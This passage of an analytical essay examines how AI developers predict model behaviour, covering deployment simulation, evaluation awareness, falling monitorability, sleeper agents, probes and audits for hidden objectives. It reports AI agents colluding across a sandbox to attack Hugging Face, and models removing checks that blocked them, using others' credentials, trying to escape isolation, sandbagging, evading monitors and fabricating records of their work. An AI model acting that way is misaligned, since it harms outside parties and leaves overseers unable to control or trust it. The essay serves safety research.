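| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of larger changes. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, it was right 12 times (92 per cent), against 7 (54 per cent) for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the 13 cases concern extremist content, where the Challenging Prompts had produced no unsafe replies from either model and so predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7, which is a much less striking lead. The zero scores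 do reveal a weakness of the older test, because a score that starts at zero can't show a fall and one that stays there may miss a rise.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. But a forecaster who expects no change would get a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

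The main registered test had a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents. Deployment simulation did better than the unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It beat the rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a copying error that had made the unchanged-rate forecast for fabricated facts look much worse than it was. Both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison, and they published the results from before and after.

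One argument for the simulation is that developers who assume no change will never predict that a new model will be worse. Where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. However, developers can't identify these categories before release, because they know only which changes the simulation predicts, not which will occur.

In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecast differs from GPT-5.2's rate in use by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall but the rate rose, so the forecast would have been falsely reassuring. Comparing the forecast with a real earlier rate is a harsher test of direction than the one Williams and colleagues used, which compares two simulated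 rates so that some of the simulation's bias cancels out.

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

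### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two causes. They replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the new replies with the real ones. Any systematic difference must come from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared these replays with replays of older conversations from GPT-5.2 to isolate the effect of the conversations.

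The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since addressed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This makes the failure on calculator hacking more hopeful than it first looks, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the two errors can partly cancel, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

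Rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues had drawn their conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

### Whether the model could tell that it was a simulation

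Replayed conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to sort conversations into tests and real use, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and searched it for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. The 5.1 per cent figure is from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

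| Conversations | Sorted as tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use |
| Conventional alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |

The sorter was about 18 times as likely to label a conversation as a test when it came from a conventional test as when it came from real use. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. It seemed to recognise conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

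This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 mostly could not tell the simulation from real use. The model may still have recognised the simulation without saying so, because two of the three measures depend on what it writes in its reasoning. A more capable model might also notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, and an average over ordinary chats could hide what happens in the conversations that matter for safety. According to a comment under the online post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both simulated and real use. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour.

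### Rare and unfamiliar misbehaviour

Developers also want to know about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for such misbehaviour and found none. They conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies.

To calculate that threshold, the researchers assumed that their search finds every new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286 per cent should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 per cent. The three-over-n rule would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that somebody will notice a behaviour from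 a single example.

The assumption of a perfect search is the weak part. Williams and colleagues could test it on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which had appeared with GPT-5.1. They found that their automatic search of a simulated deployment would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, describes a more demanding check of a related monitor for coding agents. The testers removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then reran it on examples of that kind that it had rated at the second-highest severity level. It still rated 95 per cent of them at the third-highest level or above, but fewer than half kept their original rating. Human reviewers mainly looked at the top two levels at the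 time, so they could have missed more than half of such cases.

Behaviour that is rarer still may not appear at all. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for such behaviour by deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting the rates afterwards. Elicitation probabilities could also help, since they reveal risk in queries that have not yet produced a bad reply. OpenAI still considers it necessary to try deliberately to make a model fail.

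### Agents that can change things

Testers can replay a chat with little more than its text. Replaying an AI agent's task is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading and editing files or sending requests over a network, and the results depend on the state of the files and remote systems at the time. If testers connect an unreleased model to the live systems, it might do the damage they are trying to predict.

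OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To test realism, they showed a separate model a real and an imitated version of the end of a task and asked it to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of the extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

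When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real internal use. These checks suggest that the imitation is good enough to reproduce an existing model's behaviour. A new model may approach a task differently, and the original record is then less useful for predicting what its tools would have returned.

### Scores for later models and from outside

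Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is above chance, so outsiders can make rough forecasts. But OpenAI's researchers ran the test, so it isn't an independent replication. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for those of other developers, because it came from ChatGPT users.

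OpenAI has published forecasts with several releases. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534 per cent of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because other safeguards operate alongside the model. The later study measured 63 per 100,000, although the two figures may treat blocked replies differently. OpenAI used such estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations, and an error of this size would not have mattered much for that purpose.

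For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 and called the method "still experimental", with sometimes significant biases. The simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all too low, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. If the same bias persisted, the true rate for GPT-5.5 would be about 100 per 100,000. This correction may not apply, because OpenAI was still changing the method, but nobody could have suggested it without scores for the earlier forecasts. A system card released with a model cannot include the score for that model's forecast, which requires a second publication after some weeks of use.

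*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that in a more recent simulation OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The method has often predicted changes of this size correctly in chat, but this result still has to be checked against the rate in real use. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

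Even a method that scores well depends on conversations people had with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues found that this caused only modest errors within the GPT-5 series, where each model could do much the same things as the one before. They warn against assuming the same when a new model's abilities change how people use it. If a new model can work alone for a week, users will give it week-long tasks, but few such requests will appear in conversations with an earlier model that could not do them.

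## Inferring how more capable AI systems will behave from current ones

The models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were similar enough that old conversations helped predict how a new model would behave. It is harder to predict the behavior of a future model that could do something catastrophic, such as taking control away from its developers, if none of the models they tested were capable of it. The developers may learn a lot from the weaker models, but if the stronger one behaves badly in a way they didn't predict, there might be nobody able to correct it.

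### The argument from untested capability

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the development of AI into two periods. Before, no AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, at least one is. Aligning a system means getting it to behave as its developers intend, and the argument is that alignment achieved Before has to hold After:

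1. Developers can learn from failed tests only Before, because a failure After might kill them.
2. The safety claim that matters most is about After.
3. A system with a real chance to take over faces a different choice from any that testers have observed, and becoming that capable may also change how it thinks.
4. Inferring its behaviour from earlier tests therefore requires a theory of how such minds work and how they change.
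5. Nobody can have tested that theory After, and theories of complicated systems often fail at the first attempt in fundamentally new conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this inference to choosing a dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would abuse absolute power over the country, so you make him mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so you can infer little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

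A tester could try to make a weak AI system believe it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system that is easy enough to fool, and that a system actually capable of taking over won't be. They object similarly to having several superintelligent systems police one another, because developers would also have to get that arrangement right the first time.

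Some of the premises are more contentious than others. It is close to a truism that developers can learn only from failures they survive, and it is hard to deny that behaviour may change with opportunity, because this claims only a possibility. These two premises are enough to show that good behaviour Before is weak evidence about After. A system that would stay trustworthy and one that would turn on its developers once it could win may both pass every test, in which case passing has a likelihood ratio of one. But the argument doesn't show that the system will turn on its developers. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need separate claims about what kind of goals training produces, and someone who rejects those claims can accept all five steps and still expect a good outcome.

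The main crux is whether a theory is needed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they understand a system well, and SKB's case for copper under a future ice sheet depends on this kind of understanding. They doubt that AI researchers have such an understanding. They give the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made accurate predictions in a huge range of cases but fails at speeds close to that of light. One of the few advance signs was that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than the theory predicted. A regulator deciding whether to approve a near-light-speed delivery, with everyone's lives at stake, would have had to refuse because of that small anomaly, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

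This example was chosen because the theory failed, so it can't show how often well-tested theories fail. It does show that an unexplained anomaly in a current model may matter more for predicting how later models will behave than thousands of expected results.

### What developers learn from one release to the next

AI developers reply that capability grows in steps, and that each step teaches them something about the next. They call this approach iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. According to OpenAI, better results on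 tests built from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use.

The length of a task can cause such surprises by itself. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. In a test of ten steps, it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so at least once. In a task of 2,000 steps, the chance is about 86 per cent, although the model has not changed. Testers who knew the rate per step could have predicted this increase, but not an action that only makes sense after a long series of failed attempts.

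Gradual progress might also provide precursors. A system that would eventually turn on its developers might first pass through a stage in which it tried and failed clumsily. Suppose that such a flaw would cause a noticeable attempt in any one generation of models with probability 0.6, while sound models would cause a false alarm with probability 0.05. A generation without any attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, in favour of soundness. Four such generations would have a combined ratio of about 32 if they were independent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that flawed models learn to wait before they learn to attempt anything, the combined ratio is

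0.95⁴ ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁴) ≈ 3.7

How reassuring gradual progress is therefore depends on when concealment begins. A commenter on the online post *The Problem* thinks three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Responding to this kind of optimism, a commenter on *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that developers must still generalise from Before to After, even if the path between them is continuous. Both can be right, because more steps give developers more chances to find mistakes, but at some step a system will still have a dangerous option for the first time.

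OpenAI now accepts that it needs more than test scores before taking such steps. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this goal an aspiration. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That admission comes close to conceding the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's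 argument.

The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, alignment tests, written dissent before a run, approval by senior staff, and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he wants developers to count a harmful attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. This change is sensible because failed attempts are among the precursors that gradual progress is supposed to provide.

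InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed in late 2026 that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. For the first of these levels, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, since OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability grows.

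### When a model recognises the test

Any such scheme requires indicators that keep their meaning from one generation to the next. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence that one such indicator was changing. During a single training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) also reports causal evidence that this awareness affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed their alignment was being tested than when they did not.

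Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects 2 per cent of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9 per cent. If it suspects 80 per cent of them, the measured rate is 1.8 per cent. The developer would see the measured rate fall by nearly two thirds, while the rate in real use stayed at 5 per cent.

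Later work shows that awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles that came up during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures for a test of whether coding agents respect warnings:

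| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap between success in use and in the test | 10.2–37.4 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Reasoning that mentions a test, during the test | 57.0–83.7% |
| Reasoning that mentions a test, during real use | 4.6–23.5% |
| Success in the test overall | 46.1% |
| Success when the model guessed the purpose correctly | 61.3% |
| Success when it thought the test was about resisting planted instructions | 22.8% |

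A plausible explanation for the last row is that the agent mistakes a genuine warning for a malicious instruction. Attackers sometimes hide such instructions in the material an agent reads, and a good agent ignores them. The agent may therefore ignore the warning to pass the test it thinks it is taking.

Correlation alone couldn't establish this, because the runs in which a model guessed correctly may also have been easier. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success substantially in opposite directions. They acknowledge that their tests matched real cases only approximately. The sample was also small, with six models from one developer.

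These results are compatible with the earlier ones on covert actions, since in both cases the models seem to have behaved as they thought the test required. Models behave better in a test for covert action when they guess its purpose correctly, but many guessed wrong in the test on warnings. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error depends on what the model believes. If a developer reworded the test so that every model understood its purpose, the average might rise towards 61 per cent without any change in how the models treat warnings in use, and the higher score would be easy to misread.

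The problem is likely to grow as models become more capable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to make a model fail. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation is better at detecting tests because it notices inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular action. An environment that seemed real to one model may look artificial to the next, even in deployment simulation if the imitated tools are inconsistent. The same test can therefore measure different things in successive models, so scores may improve steadily even if behaviour does not.

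### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. A model that plans to cheat may write the plan down, so a monitor may notice it before any harm occurs. Monitorability is how reliably someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The more monitorable a model is, the stronger the evidence that an absence of suspicious reasoning gives that it is not misbehaving.

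OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The trade outlet Forkast puts the score for this kind of control at 60.9 per cent for Astra, against 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

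The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because it drew about half as many flags in the simulated coding tasks. These two findings can't be judged separately. The number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices:

rate of flags = rate of misbehaviour × chance of detection

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80 per cent of these cases, which gives 80 flags. If a newer model produces 40 flags in the same number of tasks, this could mean that misbehaviour has halved, or that it has stayed the same and the monitor now catches only 40 per cent of cases.

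There are good reasons not to assume the worse explanation for Astra. The testers mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do rather than what it does in ordinary work. Monitors can also examine actions such as deleting a file, which a model can't hide by leaving them out of its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and its other alignment tests also favoured Astra. But OpenAI accepts that developers need ways to check alignment without relying on written reasoning. Until developers have such methods, a low number of flags from a less monitorable model is weaker evidence of alignment than the same number from an earlier model.

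Forkast also writes that Astra carries out part of its computation in a repeated internal process that is harder to read than text. OpenAI's overview does not give this as a reason for the decline. If Forkast is right, monitors could not recover what they used to see by reading the remaining text more closely.

### When the measurement runs out of range

Developers also need to know when a model has entered a new regime. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

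Estimates of a model's ability become uncertain before the model reaches the limit of what a test can measure. Suppose that only five tasks in a test take longer than 16 hours and a model completes three of them. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. This result is compatible with a model that mostly fails at week-long work and with one that almost always succeeds. Repeating the same five tasks many times would make the result for those tasks more precise, but would provide little information about other long tasks.

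Developers often argue that a model is safe partly because it can't do something. Once a model's abilities exceed what the tests can measure, that argument loses its support, even if no failure has occurred. An ice sheet approaching a repository would be obvious, but an AI developer may have a model that can work for weeks without help before anyone has a test that could show it.

OpenAI's leaders suggest basing capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to write week-long tasks. However, InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity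 might show that a new model is more capable than the last, but not which dangerous task it can now do.

### Hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Evaluation awareness raises the possibility that a model will behave well in every test and badly under some condition the testers never created. To find out whether standard methods would detect such a model, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Tests that never mentioned 2024 did not distinguish such a model from one without the hidden behaviour, however many were run, because each result was equally likely from either model (a likelihood ratio of one).

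Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved better during testing but just as badly when the trigger appeared.

This is a reason for caution whenever developers train a model until it passes. Suppose that 20 per cent of candidate models have a fault that the tests reveal and 5 per cent have one that they can't reveal. Retraining fixes nine in ten of the visible faults and hides the rest. Every candidate now passes, but 7 per cent have a hidden fault, up from 5. The test still did more good than harm, because the share with any fault fell from 25 to 7 per cent. Repeating the same test would not reveal any of the remaining faults.

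The experiments show that if conditional behaviour of this kind did arise, a record of good results would not reveal it, and the usual remedy might not work. They don't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers built it into the models.

Model internals offer another kind of indicator. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to behave badly only when a prompt contains a trigger. They built a simple classifier, called a probe, from the numbers such a model computes as it reads. They trained the probe on how those numbers differed between contrasting answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, although its training included no examples of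 that behaviour.

This result is striking, but it has two limits. First, the probe reacts when the trigger is present, so testers who never mention 2024 would still see nothing before release. The probe is more useful for monitoring a model during use, but even a low error rate may be too high. If a model misbehaves once in a million replies, a probe that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal replies would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Second, bad behaviour installed by researchers may leave a clearer internal signal than bad behaviour that develops by itself.

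In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The successful teams had access to both, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of inspecting internals. It does suggest that an outsider who can only question the model is at a serious disadvantage.

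In November 2026, OpenAI gave some outsiders more than that. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse model internals, including during training runs. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing these claims:

- Training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' intentions.
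- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The claims support each other only if somebody checks them in different ways. For example, the finding that no model attempted subversion during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence about what training rewarded is more valuable because it doesn't depend on a model revealing its behaviour. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz objects that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

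### What the incidents of 2026 added

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber capabilities. METR investigated for OpenAI and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation would score them.

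Tests of single agents could not have shown this. Suppose such tests had established that an agent attacks an outside company in at most one case in 1,000. If the agents had acted independently, about one of the 1,200 would have attacked. Since 700 did, they cannot have been acting independently. The same assumption would fail if one chemical error made thousands of canisters fail together. Because the agents could influence each other, the whole group needed testing, and nobody had intended to test that.

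These agents also went beyond evaluation awareness and acted on the test itself by trying to learn about the scoring. In a repository, by contrast, nothing deliberately interferes with the instruments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also concludes from the breach that a developer should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other computers, as its only protection against highly capable models. OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. This is a better test than an earlier model's failure to escape, because it tries the barrier against the capabilities it has to contain, but it can't cover the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

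The UK AI Security Institute found a different warning sign before Astra's release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a version without OpenAI's cyber safeguards in a fully simulated environment. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of the runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

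This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. However, completing an attack requires the ability to do it as well as the willingness to try. The results would be the same as those observed if both models started such an attack in 40 per cent of the runs, but Sol finished about a sixth of its attempts and Astra nearly three quarters. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, but it would be more dangerous because it would succeed more often. A developer who counted only completed attacks would have underestimated how often Sol attempted them.

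OpenAI looks for such faults by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power and asking them to find failures. According to Infobae, these audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. In a separate internal case, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages. These actions come from pursuing a task too single-mindedly and don't require a wish to take over, so it is plausible that stronger models will do similar things with greater effect.

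Pre-release evidence led OpenAI to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model had become worse in two respects: it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

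The decision shows that a test can be useful without being able to prove a model safe. A model that recognised these tests and understood them would presumably have tried to pass, so its failures are hard to dismiss. They could still have overstated the problem, since Hsu and Arnesen found that tests sometimes make models look worse than they are in use. But a false alarm would only have delayed a product, so OpenAI could act without settling the question. It hopes to train further models from the same base. When one of them passes, OpenAI will need to know whether retraining has removed the dishonesty or only the signs of it.

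The incidents also affect the argument about precursors, because developers can no longer say that several generations have passed without any model exceeding its authority or working against its containment. Someone who expected clumsy attempts to come before competent ones should count the 2026 record as evidence against the safety of later models. The record is also evidence that warnings can appear early enough for people to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this but consider it insufficient.

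### How AI differs from a repository

Assessing either a repository or a series of AI models means using results from tested conditions to judge untested ones. The table compares the evidence available in each case.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear waste repository | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Established physics and chemistry, with uncertain local conditions | No settled theory linking training to later behaviour |
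| Response to observation | None, although instruments may damage barriers | The model may recognise a test and act differently |
| Object of the claim | One facility, for 100,000 years | Successive models, each in use for a limited time |
| Arrival of a new regime | Slow, with a geological record of earlier cycles | Possibly within months, with no earlier example |
| Repetition | Decades for one field test | Thousands of runs in a short time |
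| Test object | A dummy canister that resembles the real one | An exact copy of the model |
| Inspection | Very limited after burial | Every internal number is available, but most are hard to interpret |

The lack of theory is the most serious disadvantage. In the dispute over copper in oxygen-free water, calculations from known chemistry limited the possible answers even though the experiment at Äspö was ambiguous. No comparable calculation limits how much a model's honesty could change when it gains a new ability. Researchers know the rules by which training adjusts a model, but they can't yet use those rules to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

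Because copper is passive, a surprising result also has fewer possible explanations. The sensor may have failed or the model of corrosion may be wrong, but the copper has no information about what the inspector hopes to find. An AI tester also has to consider that the system may have this information. That possibility weakens good results most, although the tests on warnings show that it can distort bad ones too.

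An AI developer can predict how the next model will behave and check the prediction within months, whereas SKB will not find out whether its predictions for the next ice age were right. Over time, these checks produce a record of how well inferences from one model to the next have worked. Suppose that ten transitions in a row had brought no serious surprise. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of another success, the next transition would go well with a probability of 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That is not reassuring if the next model could cause a catastrophe, and the rule assumes that the eleventh transition is like the others. SKB relies on the same copper shell to protect the fuel throughout the claimed period, but a new AI model may differ from the old one in ways that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the difference could be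 larger still if AI systems design their own successors.

AI models are easy to test repeatedly, which is an advantage, particularly for finding rare failures. A tester can start a model from exactly the same point 10,000 times, or change one word in the instructions and start again, whereas an engineer cannot bury the same canister twice. But the copies share every hidden fault, so running a million of them gives more information about how the model handles varied requests than about a single flaw that would affect every copy under new conditions.

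Inspecting models' internals may eventually matter more. SKB keeps cables out of the clay because they could let water through, but reading the numbers inside a model doesn't damage it. Researchers can also change some of those numbers in a copy and observe the effect, to test whether an internal signal causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. If they could identify the mechanism that makes a model honest and show that it survives further training, they would have a reason to expect continued honesty that doesn't depend on long observation, much as SKB has in the slow diffusion of sulphide through clay.
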